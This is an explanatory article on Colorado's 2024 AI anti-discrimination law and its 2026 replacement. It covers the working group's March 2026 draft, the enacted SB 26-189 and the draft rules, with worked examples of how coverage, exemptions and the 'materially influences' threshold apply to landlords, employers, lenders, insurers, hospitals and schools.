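# How Colorado's March 2026 working group proposal changes the duties on high-risk AI

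## Colorado's 2024 AI law and the March 2026 proposal to replace it

In May 2024 Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), a law against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or medical care. It was the first comprehensive law of its kind in the United States. Its duties never took effect because the legislature postponed them once and then, in May 2026, replaced them with Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), which starts on January 1, 2027. The 2026 Act is based on a bill that a working group convened by Governor Jared Polis published in March 2026 (the March draft).

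The 2024 Act and the March draft cover much the same decisions. The Act mainly required a business to examine a system for discrimination before using it on anyone. The draft shifts the main burden to telling people that the business uses such a system, keeping records, and giving anyone who receives an unfavorable decision an explanation and a way to get human review.

### How the 2024 Act worked

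The law addressed the use of AI to evaluate people, by governments as well as companies, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026). It was not aimed at deepfakes or fraud. It regulated "high-risk" systems. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) quotes the statute's definition, which includes any AI system that makes, or is "a substantial factor in making," a consequential decision. The law placed duties on developers, the companies that create such systems, and on deployers, the organizations that use them.

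Suppose a property manager in Denver licenses software that scores rental applicants on their credit, income and past evictions, and rejects most applicants with low scores. The software company is the developer and the property manager is the deployer. Under the 2024 law, before anyone applied, the software company would have had to give the property manager documentation of the known or foreseeable risks of discrimination and a summary of how it governed the data behind the scores. The property manager would have had to adopt a written risk management policy and complete an impact assessment. According to Arnold & Porter, the assessment had to cover the system's intended uses, foreseeable risks of discrimination, categories of data processed, known limitations and plans for monitoring it once in use. Before using the system to decide on an application, the property manager would also have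 had to give the applicant a notice stating the system's purpose and the nature of the decision and explaining the right to opt out of profiling.

The law imposed these duties whether or not anyone suffered discrimination. A property manager whose software treated every applicant fairly would still have needed the policy and the assessment. A reasonable argument for this approach is that a rejected applicant sees only one refusal and cannot tell whether the software scores disabled applicants or veterans lower as a group. Someone who tests the whole system might find out.

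Critics of the 2024 law objected to its cost, and the loudest complaints came from organizations that had bought their software rather than built it. The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) reported that small businesses, schools and hospitals said the law would penalize them for bias in their systems even when the bias originated in an open-source system. Roger Gose, director of technology for the Garfield County school district, told the newspaper that small and medium-sized districts had neither the money nor the staff to comply.

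### Two years of attempts to change it

Polis signed the bill reluctantly. He worried about Colorado "going it alone" and asked policymakers to address the technology industry's fears. Within about a month, in a June 2024 open letter, he committed to revising the law, as did Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would enforce it, and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, its main sponsor. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised to work for consistency with other states' laws and said they "remain open to delays in the implementation". Weiser later told legislators, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), that the 2024 bill had moved quickly and "would have benefited from a more fulsome process."

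The letter also listed changes to consider, including two summarized in The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025). One was to concentrate regulation on developers and take pressure off small businesses that use third-party software. The other was to rely on traditional enforcement by the attorney general instead of proactive disclosure. The March draft went some way toward the second by dropping the assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It did much less about the first, because every duty it imposes toward the affected person falls on the deployer.

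A first task force, chaired by Rodriguez, spent the second half of 2024 looking for a compromise. Its 26 members included lobbyists and four lawmakers. Its final report, the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), came out in February 2025 and recorded more disagreement than agreement, according to The Gazette. Rodriguez still introduced an amending bill, SB 25-318, on April 28, about ten days before the session ended. Technology companies and venture capitalists attacked it immediately. Rodriguez killed the bill when few of the participants would back it, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). One obstacle was that developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for how a customer uses a model after its release, as IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes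 in special legislative session* reported.

Polis then put the law on the agenda of a six-day special session that opened on August 21, 2025. Cuts in federal funding were the main reason for the session, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Law Tests Gov. Jared Polis as Special Session Begins* (2025). Two competing rewrites of the law failed because of disagreements over liability, including over a proposal to make developers and deployers jointly liable. With days left, Rodriguez proposed a delay instead. The legislature agreed, and SB 25B-004 moved the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026 without changing any of the duties.

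If the legislature did nothing in its spring 2026 session, the 2024 Act would take effect as written on that new date, an outcome almost none of the negotiators wanted.

### The working group

Polis convened the second group in a letter dated October 13, 2025, and it first met three days later. He asked for policies that would reduce bias and avoid ambiguity, and told members to look at other states' laws, including California's.

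The Gazette counted 19 members in the working group and two more without votes, while The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* gave 18, drawn from AI developers, agencies and companies that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups. Either way, the group was smaller than the 2024 task force. Polis also changed the makeup, with no lawmakers or lobbyists and only five people returning from the earlier body, including Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado. A professional facilitator, whom The Gazette did not name, was to run the discussions, as Furman had suggested a year before.

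The group met in private. According to TSS Colorado, business and technology groups were often on one side and civil-rights and labor groups on the other. Adam Burrows, co-founder of the investment firm Range Ventures, and Sam Gilman of the Community Economic Defense Project, a consumer group, carried messages between them. Burrows told The Gazette that liability and enforcement alone took hundreds of hours. The final vote was delayed several times, partly over whether to exempt hospitals and insurers altogether, and members were still negotiating the night before the proposal was released.

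Negotiating in private probably helped the members compromise, but most legislators and most companies with a stake in the outcome had no part in the deal. In *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, Coltrain and Klamann called the group "by design, a small, cloistered group" and noted that its members had not agreed on how to get the text through the Capitol.

### The March draft

Polis announced the working group's proposal on March 17, 2026. The AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) is a complete 13-page bill, though most news reports called it a "framework." It is marked "Version: KILO" and contains definitions, duties, enforcement provisions and an effective date of January 1, 2027. A legislator still had to introduce it.

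The March draft's first section repeals and reenacts part 17 of article 1 of title 6 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, the part of the state's consumer protection law that held the 2024 Act. This means it strikes out the part's whole text and puts new text under the same numbers, so a citation needs to specify which version it refers to. For example, section 6-1-1703 covered the deployer's risk management policy and impact assessment in the 2024 Act, but in the March draft it is a single paragraph on keeping records for three years.

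The draft replaces the term "high-risk AI system" with "covered ADMT." ADMT, or automated decision-making technology, processes personal information and computes outputs used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. It is "covered" when someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. A deployer is any "person doing business in Colorado," including a company or other organization, that deploys such a system.

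The definition of developer is longer, because a modern scoring tool often passes through several hands. A business becomes a developer under the draft in any of these ways:

- It develops, sells, leases, licenses or otherwise makes a covered ADMT commercially available.
- It builds a component designed, marketed or contracted for use in a covered ADMT.
- It deliberately changes an existing tool's intended or marketed use so that the tool becomes a covered ADMT.

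In the rental example, the company that licenses the scoring software is a developer, and so is a supplier that markets an eviction-history module for tenant screening. A firm is not a developer if its component ends up in the product without its actual knowledge, or if an unaffiliated business has converted its product to a different use. The draft also excludes anyone who builds a tool solely for internal purposes. A property manager who writes a scoring program and uses it only in their own buildings is therefore just a deployer, but would also become a developer by licensing the program to other landlords.

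That property manager has much less to do before launch, when a prominent public notice that the business uses covered ADMT for such decisions is enough. The heavier duties apply once the system has been used in a decision to reject an applicant. Within thirty days, the manager must describe the decision and the software's role in it, and tell the applicant how to get more information, correct wrong data and request a human review. The software company must still supply documentation about the system's intended uses and known limitations, but neither business has to assess the system for discrimination in advance.

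### What "unanimous" meant

Polis called the result "a unanimous agreement." The vote was unanimous, but nearly every participant voted yes with "targeted revisions," meaning they wanted amendments, and Coltrain and Klamann pointed out that each member might want different ones. Burrows said he was one of the few to support the text as it stood. The Colorado Technology Association was among those asking for revisions. Even the governor's office, as quoted by MeriTalk, left "refinements to be addressed during the legislative process."

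Support was still broad. Furman praised the draft's treatment of liability and hoped most of the text would survive. Gose thought school districts could work with it. Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project called it "real progress toward fairer technology accountability." Robinson was more guarded and said the path ahead was "clear as mud." Among the 2024 Act's sponsors, Representative Brianna Titone told KUNC that there were "many caveats" to the yes votes, and Rodriguez said he wanted a law with strong enforcement.

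### From draft to law, and from law to rules

Rodriguez became a lead sponsor of the bill that followed, SB 26-189. Lawmakers introduced it on May 1, 2026, with the session due to close on May 13, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act*. By then, a December 2025 executive order critical of state AI laws and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had added federal pressure. The bill passed with broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), and The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* described the support as near-unanimous. Several who voted for the bill said they had reservations about how much it had weakened the 2024 Act. Polis signed it on May 14, about six weeks before the 2024 Act would have taken effect.

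The 2026 Act keeps the March draft's general design, but its text differs. For example, the draft gave a business ninety days to fix an alleged violation and avoid civil penalties, while the enacted law gives sixty. Articles from March 2026 that report ninety days are describing the draft. The names of the laws also vary between sources. Lawyers usually call the 2024 Act the Colorado AI Act. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) calls it the Anti-Discrimination in AI Act and reserves "ADMT Act" for the 2026 law, but the Colorado Attorney General's web page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* also uses "ADMT Act" for the 2024 bill.

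The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules filling in the statute's details before January 1, 2027. Attorney General Weiser's office took informal comments until July 13 and filed proposed rules on August 11, in a package that also covers a separate chatbot law. It planned to circulate a revision by September 23, but the interim draft is dated October 6. A public hearing followed on October 26.

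At that stage, business groups asked for changes and more time, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said final rules would arrive only shortly before the law took effect and asked that duties under them begin at least twelve months after publication.

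As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Attorney General Weiser had adopted final rules. The latest known version was the interim draft of October 6, which is not binding. The statute applies from January 1, 2027, even if the rules are not final. Weiser leaves office a few days later because of term limits, so his successor will handle most of the enforcement.

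## The decisions, people and organizations covered

Nearly all the duties in the 2024 Act, the March draft and the 2026 Act depend on a "consequential decision" about a person. All three texts cover a landlord who uses software to score rental applicants. They differ on prices, fraud checks, job advertisements and most of the health care industry.

### Eight areas become seven

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a decision as consequential if it had "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident received something in one of eight areas, or on its cost or terms. The statute did not define a similarly significant effect. The AI Policy Working Group's proposal dropped the phrase and described some of the areas in more detail. *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeats most of those descriptions.

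| Area | 2024 Act | March draft | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Enrollment or an education opportunity | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Employment | Employment or an employment opportunity | Adds the state wage law's definitions of employer and employee | Must create, or be able to create, an employer-employee relationship |
| Housing | "Housing," with no definition | Lease or purchase of residential real estate in Colorado | As in the draft |
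| Finance | A financial or lending service | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Insurance | "Insurance," with no definition | Includes underwriting, pricing, coverage, claims and other decisions that materially affect access to benefits | As in the draft |
| Health care | Health-care services | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Government | An essential government service | Essential services and public benefits, including eligibility and renewal | As in the draft |
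| Legal services | A legal service | Not covered | Not covered |

The draft no longer covers decisions about legal services, which matters most to people who depend on free or cheap legal help. A legal aid office that uses software to choose which tenants facing eviction get a lawyer would have been a deployer under the 2024 Act, but under the draft it would have no duties toward the tenants it turns away.

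The new wording on housing leaves out property in other states. If a national apartment company rejects a Colorado Springs resident for a flat in Wyoming, the 2024 Act would have applied as long as the company did business in Colorado, but the draft would not. The draft is also unclear about housing without a lease, such as a shelter bed, although some of it may count as a public benefit. The longer descriptions of insurance and government services probably add little to what the 2024 Act covered, but they would settle some likely arguments. For example, a family that loses a benefit at renewal would no longer have to show that a cash payment is a "service."

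Employment is the one area that legislators changed after March. Under the 2024 Act, if a ride-hailing company's software cut off a driver's account, the attorney general could have argued that the driver had lost an employment opportunity. The 2026 Act covers the driver only if the work involves an employer-employee relationship, which the company often disputes. Read literally, the Act's phrase about creating a relationship might also leave out promotions, since a person up for promotion already has one. Attorney General Weiser's office does not read it that way. The August 11 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an employer that must send an explanation to a software developer it passed over for a management job.

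The August draft rules define a financial or lending service because none of the three texts does. The definition covers loans and credit, transferring or exchanging money, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing, and installment plans, but does not mention investment advice. One example in the rules treats a bank's choice to send an overdue credit card account to a debt collector as a consequential decision, which goes further than the definition suggests.

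The 2026 Act groups the seven areas under the term "covered domain," which the working group had used in its exclusions without defining. The change mostly tidies the text, but it let the legislature rewrite the rest of the definition more clearly, including the part about prices.

### When a price or a term counts

Under the March draft, a difference in price, pay or other terms counts as a consequential decision only if it is "reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" the person's access to what is being offered. Without this limit, lenders and insurers, which set prices person by person, would have to explain a great many ordinary offers.

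Suppose a credit union's software offers one borrower a five-year loan of $20,000 at 7 percent and offers another the same loan at 9 percent. The second borrower pays about $19 more a month, or about $1,150 over five years. The test under the 2024 Act was whether the software had a significant effect on the cost, and $1,150 might well have been enough. The test under the draft is whether the higher rate is likely to keep the borrower from getting the loan or to change the deal fundamentally. The 9 percent rate probably doesn't meet that test if the borrower can afford another $19 a month.

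This makes the test poorly suited to pricing discrimination, which can consist of small differences across a large group. If the software charged most older borrowers two points more, few of them would lose the loan, and the rest would have no right to an explanation. The lender also makes the first judgment about what is likely, because a borrower normally sees only one offer.

The draft defines a consequential decision as one "relating to" any of the seven areas, then adds that the term "includes" decisions that materially affect access, and prices likely to limit access. A court could read the added sentence as an illustration of the definition or as a limit on it. The Colorado General Assembly replaced this wording with two routes. Under the first, a decision qualifies if it relates to a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for something in a covered domain,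 and the effect no longer has to be material. Under the second, a decision about a price or another term qualifies only if it meets the access test. Compensation appears in both routes, so an employer whose software sets slightly different raises for similar workers could find support for either answer on whether those decisions qualify.

Weiser's office appears to read the price test broadly in the August draft rules. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a $2,500 security deposit on a three-bedroom apartment when other tenants have paid between $1,500 and $2,500. The landlord must send an explanation, even though nothing in the example indicates that the tenant might lose the apartment over the higher deposit. Landlords can rely on this example only to a limited extent, because the rules cannot change the statute and deployers must still decide for themselves whether the law requires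 a disclosure.

Even with its limits, the price test makes Colorado's 2026 Act broader than California's new rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day. California's rules apply only to the "provision or denial" of a service and do not cover insurance or government benefits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### Decisions that the draft excludes

The 2024 Act excluded certain kinds of technology, but most of those exclusions did not apply if the technology was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The March draft still excludes some tools, and it also lists decisions and activities that do not count as consequential in any of the seven areas.

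The draft excludes low-stakes or routine decisions, narrow procedural tasks and routine academic administration, but only where they do not contribute to a decision about who gets what, so these exclusions do little more than restate the definition. The exclusion for advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation has no such condition, and neither does the one for cybersecurity and fraud prevention, so these two remove decisions the law would otherwise cover.

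The draft lists customer service triage as an example of a routine decision. A bank that uses software to choose which callers reach a person first would have no duties under the draft, and probably had none under the 2024 Act, because a ten-minute wait has no significant effect on anyone's account. But if the bank used the same software to sort requests for mortgage relief, and delayed some so long that borrowers missed the deadline, the exclusion would not apply, even if the bank called this triage. The exclusion covers sorting only if it does not materially affect access.

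The March draft and the 2026 Act exclude targeted job advertising. Suppose a warehouse company pays a social media platform to show its openings to the users most likely to click, and the platform's software shows them mostly to men under forty. A woman of fifty who never sees the advertisement has lost a chance at the job. The 2024 Act had no exclusion for advertising, so the attorney general could at least have argued that the software had a significant effect on an employment opportunity. The exclusion rules out that argument, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. A practical reason for the exclusion is that an employer cannot send an explanation to everyone who did not see an advertisement.

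If the woman hears about the job elsewhere and applies, the law covers software that ranks her application and so affects whether she gets an interview. It is less clear whether the law covers a recruiter's tool that searches a database of résumés and invites the best twenty candidates to apply. The tool is a kind of search, which the draft excludes, but it also selects people for an employment opportunity.

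The draft excludes narrow procedural tasks only if they do not "contribute to" a consequential decision. The 2026 Act loosened this condition to exclude tasks that do not materially influence one. Even so, the exclusion may not cover software that rejects incomplete job applications, because the August rules treat removing an applicant from the pool for missing information as an adverse outcome that the employer must explain.

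In schools, the draft excludes classroom personalization, such as software that picks a pupil's next reading exercise. Software that decides the size of a student's scholarship affects an education opportunity, and the August rules give this as an example of a covered decision.

The fraud exclusion could do more harm to individuals. The property manager in Denver might also use a tool that detects forged pay stubs, and reject an applicant because it flags a genuine one. Under the 2024 Act, an anti-fraud tool lost its exemption once it was a substantial factor in such a decision, although a separate provision protected a business's ability to fight fraud by means other than facial recognition. The March draft excludes all activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so the manager would apparently not have to explain the rejection or offer a human review. Businesses have a fair reason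 for wanting this, because a forger can learn from a detailed explanation what to change. But an honest applicant would have no way to learn about the mistake. Some products combine a fraud score with a credit score, and their users will have to work out which part of the result the law covers.

The working group kept a limit on facial recognition. Its draft applied the exclusion to this technology only if the sole purpose was to confirm that people are who they claim to be, and not if a system compared an applicant's face with photographs of suspected fraudsters. The legislature then split the exclusion into three parts and attached the limit only to the part on economic sanctions compliance, leaving the part on fraud prevention without one. This may be a redrafting mistake, but a business that rejects someone because of a false face match could rely on the current text.

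### Who counts as a consumer

In the 2024 Act a consumer was simply an individual who lives in Colorado. The AI Policy Working Group started from the definition in the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general data protection law, and added three groups:

- employees;
- job applicants;
- any individual whose access to, eligibility for or opportunity in Colorado a business evaluates in a consequential decision.

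The third group adds people who live outside Colorado. A nurse in Nebraska who applies for an apartment in Denver is a consumer under the draft but was not one under the 2024 Act. Colorado residents keep some protection outside the state. A resident who applies for a job in Texas is a consumer if the employer does business in Colorado, because the draft covers only housing located in Colorado but does not limit jobs by location.

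The working group's proposal borrows the Colorado Privacy Act's definition of "consumer", whose second paragraph excludes people acting as employees or job applicants. The proposal contradicts itself by citing the whole definition and including employees and applicants in the same sentence. The Colorado General Assembly fixed this by citing only the first paragraph.

That paragraph covers residents who act in an individual or household context, so someone who runs a business, such as a baker applying for a loan to buy an oven, may not be a consumer. The baker could argue that the law protects "any individual" whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is being evaluated, and that the loan is such an opportunity. The 2024 Act's simpler definition would have avoided this problem.

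### How small an organization can be

The 2024 Act exempted many deployers with fewer than fifty employees from its most expensive duties. Neither the March draft nor the 2026 Act has an exemption based on size. As Zweifel-Keegan notes, the 2026 Act also applies to nonprofits, whereas California's rules apply only to businesses that pass a threshold, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or personal information on 100,000 people or households. A couple who rent out one basement apartment in Boulder and use a scoring service to choose a tenant are deployers.

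Government agencies are less clearly covered, because a deployer must be a "person doing business in Colorado." The texts list government services among the covered areas, but the definition of deployer does not mention agencies. The best evidence that public bodies are included is in the provisions on schools, which refer to deployers with a "district complaint or appeal process." Those provisions would make little sense if school districts had no duties.

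### Insurers

Neither insurers nor hospitals got the complete exemption that the working group had argued over, but hospitals came close.

A Colorado statute administered by the state's insurance commissioner already prohibits unfair discrimination in insurers' use of outside data, algorithms and predictive models. Under the 2024 Act, an insurer subject to that statute and the commissioner's rules was in "full compliance" with the Act, and so was a developer whose system the insurer used. The March draft limits this provision to "the practice of insurance." An insurer can therefore rely on the existing statute when it uses software to price a car policy, but it has the same duties as any other employer when it uses software to screen its own job applicants.

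The draft also stops treating an insurer's software supplier as automatically compliant, so the supplier apparently has to provide the same documentation as other developers. An insurer that does not qualify for the special treatment must explain adverse decisions to customers. The 2026 Act keeps this arrangement and lets the insurance commissioner adopt or update rules on consumer notices.

### Hospitals and other health care organizations

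The 2024 Act exempted a health care organization's AI-generated recommendations only if a provider had to act on them and they were "not considered to be high risk." This did little for hospitals, because the Act's main duties applied only to high-risk systems. The working group's draft goes much further, exempting every "covered entity" under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law, as well as contractors when they work for one.

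HIPAA's covered entities include health insurance plans and most hospitals, clinics and doctors. If a hospital uses software to decide which patients see a specialist, or a health plan uses it to refuse a treatment, the draft gives the patient no right to an explanation of that decision or to a human review. Health care is still one of the seven areas, but the draft regulates few health care organizations as deployers.

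Those organizations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, including automated decision systems. They can include it in the paperwork that covers patients' other rights. They also have the full set of duties when they use covered systems in employment decisions, so a hospital that uses one to score applicants for nursing jobs has the same duties to them as any other employer.

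The last obligation concerns money. If a hospital uses an automated system to determine whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance, including the state's Hospital Discounted Care, it must disclose:

- the decision and the system's role in it, in plain language;
- the types of information about the patient that it relied on;
- how to ask for a correction of inaccurate data;
- how to request human review or reconsideration, where applicable.

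The hospital can choose to publish this as a general statement in advance or to send a notice after it turns someone down. The general statement is cheaper for the hospital but much less useful to the patient, because it is written before the patient applies and can't explain the outcome. Under the 2026 Act, a hospital that chooses the notice has thirty days to send it.

Legislators narrowed the health care exemption in two other ways. Only providers that operate from a location in Colorado can use it, so a telehealth company based in another state has the ordinary duties toward its Colorado patients. The 2026 Act's section on liability for discrimination also applies to health care organizations, while the draft exempted them from the entire law except for employment decisions. But the legislature added an exemption for medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees,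 where the draft had exempted only drug makers' research and development.

### Lenders

The March draft would remove a possible exemption for banks and credit unions, so they would have the same duties as finance companies. The 2024 Act treats a bank or credit union as fully compliant if state or federal regulators examine it under AI guidance that is at least as strict as the Act and requires regular audits for discrimination and steps to reduce it. The draft would also give lenders a simpler way to send notices.

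The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to notify people they turn down for credit. The draft lets a lender add the Colorado information to that notice instead of sending a separate one, as long as the combined notice includes any required Colorado information the federal one lacks and goes out within thirty days. The August rules extend this to other organizations with federal notice duties. In one example, an employer uses software and a consumer report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and can add the Colorado information to the federal notices it sends the other 77. A bank that sends no federal notice, as in the debt collector example, must send a separate Colorado disclosure.

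AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, complained in a letter to the attorney general that exemptions for others had left the law aimed mainly at lenders. It went through the covered domains and concluded that "what's left is Financial Services." It argued that schools probably use little of this technology and that employers can avoid the law by not using it for employment purposes in Colorado.

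The complaint that the law falls mainly on financial services is partly right. Lenders use scoring software constantly and have no exemption comparable to the one for hospitals. But the law also covers hiring, which almost every organization does, and it applies to hospitals and insurers when they hire. It also covers landlords who screen tenants. Lenders, like employers, can stop using the software, though doing so might be costly.

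### Schools

The 2024 Act had no special provision for schools. The March draft has two for schools subject to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records. These schools can send the required notices and disclosures through the channels they already use under FERPA, and can handle corrections and requests for reconsideration through their existing records and appeals procedures, so they do not need to build a separate process for automated decisions. This is probably part of why Gose, the school technology director, thought districts could work with the draft.

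These provisions change only how the duties are carried out. A college that uses software to cut a student's scholarship must still explain the decision and offer a reasonable way to request corrections and reconsideration. The 2026 Act keeps the same arrangement. A private high school not subject to FERPA must follow the ordinary procedure, as one of the August examples shows.

FERPA procedures work better for current students than for applicants, because the federal law gives rights over records only to people who have attended the institution. Rejected applicants usually have no FERPA process to use, so a college that lets software influence admissions will need to give them another way to correct their data and ask for reconsideration.

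## When an automated tool counts as covered

A landlord or employer who makes a consequential decision has duties under these laws only if a certain kind of software played a large enough part in it. The 2024 Act regulated artificial intelligence systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision. The March draft and the 2026 Act instead regulate automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" one. It is harder to determine whether a tool materially influences a decision than whether it is ADMT, and Attorney General Weiser's office has revised its reading of "materially influences" twice since August 2026.

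### From artificial intelligence to ADMT

In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly defined an artificial intelligence system as a machine-based system that "infers from the inputs" it receives how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Because the definition depends on how the software works and doesn't mention people, it covers a chess program as well as a credit model.

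Under the AI Policy Working Group's proposal, software is automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it processes personal information and produces an output that helps with a decision about an individual. It does not have to infer or learn anything.

This makes the new category cover more simple software. Suppose the property manager in Denver uses a program that gives an applicant three points for a credit score above 700 and two for an income of three times the rent, subtracts four for a past eviction, and rejects anyone with fewer than three points. A person wrote every rule, and the program only adds up the points. Under the 2024 Act, its maker could have argued that it infers nothing and so is not artificial intelligence. That argument might have failed, because the Act listed calculators and spreadsheets among its excluded technologies, and there was little reason to exclude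 them if plain arithmetic could never qualify. Under the March draft, the program is ADMT because it processes personal information and produces a score, whether or not it infers anything.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the attorney general to exclude such programs. In its October comments, Crenshaw asked for confirmation that threshold checks and "if-then" rules are not covered, because they exercise no discretion of their own. They don't, and they are much easier to explain than a machine-learning model. But an applicant rejected under a fixed rule because of somebody else's eviction record needs a correction as much as anyone.

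The 2026 Act replaced "personal information," which the draft left undefined, with "personal data" as the Colorado Privacy Act defines it. That definition excludes publicly available information, including government records. The exclusion probably leaves only a small gap in coverage, because even a tool that scored tenants only on court eviction filings would have to process details from the rental application to find the right filings.

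### Tools that the definition leaves out

The working group's proposal excludes a list of everyday technologies, such as firewalls, spell-checkers and data storage. Unlike most of the 2024 Act's exclusions, these still apply when the technology becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision, though this hardly matters for a firewall.

The draft excludes spreadsheets if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning or large language models. If the property manager puts the points formula into a spreadsheet and reads the totals, the spreadsheet is apparently not ADMT, although a purpose-built program using the same formula is. It is unclear whether a spreadsheet that adds up the points and prints "reject" still requires human analysis.

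The exclusion for summarizing tools removes more. It applies to a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for a human reviewer. Suppose a recruiter has a language model condense each résumé into four sentences and reads only those. If the model omits an applicant's most relevant job, the applicant may not get an interview as a result. The 2024 Act would have covered this use, since its definition of a substantial factor included "any content" about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. The March draft and the 2026 Act apparently do not cover it.

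Much then depends on the word "solely." A summary that describes an applicant as "a frequent job-changer" also contains a judgment. Another exclusion, in the definition of a consequential decision, suggests that a ranked list would not qualify even if a vendor described it as "organized" information. That exclusion protects summarizing and organizing only if the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially affects the outcome. The tool must also present information "for human review of administrative processing," which is probably a slip for "or administrative processing," though the legislature kept it. Read literally, the phrase would limit the first exclusion to office paperwork, which does not include hiring decisions.

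General chatbots are the other large exclusion. The 2024 Act excluded a chatbot if its use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, but again only until someone made it a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The March draft sets two conditions:

- Nobody contracts for, advertises, markets, configures or intends the chatbot for use in consequential decisions.
- An acceptable use policy prohibits generating content for such decisions.

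These conditions suit the company that makes the chatbot, but they work less well when a customer ignores the policy. If a recruiter pastes thirty résumés into a general chatbot and asks for the best five, the employer could argue under the draft that the chatbot is still excluded, because its maker never intended this use and the policy forbids it. If that argument succeeded, the employer would owe the applicants nothing because the recruiter had broken the policy. In the 2026 Act, the Colorado General Assembly added the words "by a person," so the exclusion fails if a person intends the use. The recruiter did intend it, which probably makes the employer a deployer, while the chatbot's maker has no duties for a use it did not offer.

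CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked for a presumption that the law does not cover general-purpose AI tools when a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the tool's output.

### The two thresholds

Whether ADMT is covered depends on how someone uses it, so the same résumé software can be covered at one company and not at another. Coverage of high-risk systems under the 2024 Act also depended on use. The legislature took the new threshold from the March draft almost word for word.

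| Element | Substantial factor (2024 Act) | Materially influence (March draft and 2026 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the decision | Assists in making it | Is a factor used in making it |
| Minimum weight | None stated | More than de minimis |
| Effect on the outcome | Is capable of altering it | Affects it |
| Examples in the text | Any content, decision, prediction or recommendation about a person, used as a basis for the decision | Constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made |
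| Uses left out | None in the definition itself | Incidental, trivial or clerical uses |

The first element hardly changed. An output that assists a decision is nearly always one that somebody used in making it.

The second element is new. A "non-de minimis factor" is one that is more than trivial. Under the 2024 Act, even a small factor could count as a "substantial factor" if it assisted the decision and was capable of altering the outcome.

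The third element is the main difference on paper. An organization can work out from its own process whether an output is *capable* of altering an outcome, before it decides about anyone. Whether the output *affects* an outcome depends on the particular case. To be certain, one would have to know what the decision would have been without the software, and often even the person who made the decision doesn't know.

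### Two hundred applicants

Suppose a company advertises one job and receives 200 applications. Its software ranks the applicants by predicted fit. A recruiter reads the top 20 résumés, interviews five people and hires one.

Under the 2024 Act, the software is a substantial factor in all 200 decisions. Each rank is a prediction about an applicant, the company used it to choose whom to consider, and a different rank could have changed the result.

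Under the new test, the 180 applicants whose résumés nobody read are an easy case, because the ranking constrained the recruiter's choice and was the only reason they were rejected. The 15 applicants whose résumés the recruiter read but who were not interviewed are harder. The software helped them by putting them in the top 20, and the recruiter then turned them down. If the recruiter saw the 20 résumés in random order without scores, the software played no further part in those rejections. If the résumés appeared in ranked order, the recruiter may have read number 19 less generously than number 2, and the company would find it difficult to prove whether that happened.

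If the recruiter instead reads all 200 résumés and records a decision on each before opening the ranking out of curiosity, neither threshold is met, because the ranking did not assist the decisions and could not alter them once they were closed. The 2024 Act had a separate exclusion for tools meant to detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided they were not intended to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review.

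The thresholds give different results in a third version. The recruiter reads everything and records provisional decisions, then checks the ranking before sending any letters and drops two people from the interview list because they ranked near the bottom. The ranking could have changed any of the 200 decisions, so under the 2024 Act it was a substantial factor in all of them. But it changed only two, so on a strict reading of "affects the outcome," the company has to explain itself only to those two applicants.

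### How much higher the new test is

Some lawyers read the new test strictly. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* describes covered ADMT as technology whose output "actually affects the outcome." Davis Polk added the word "actually," but it fairly describes the difference between "affects" and "capable of altering." Zweifel-Keegan also calls the 2026 Act narrower than its predecessor.

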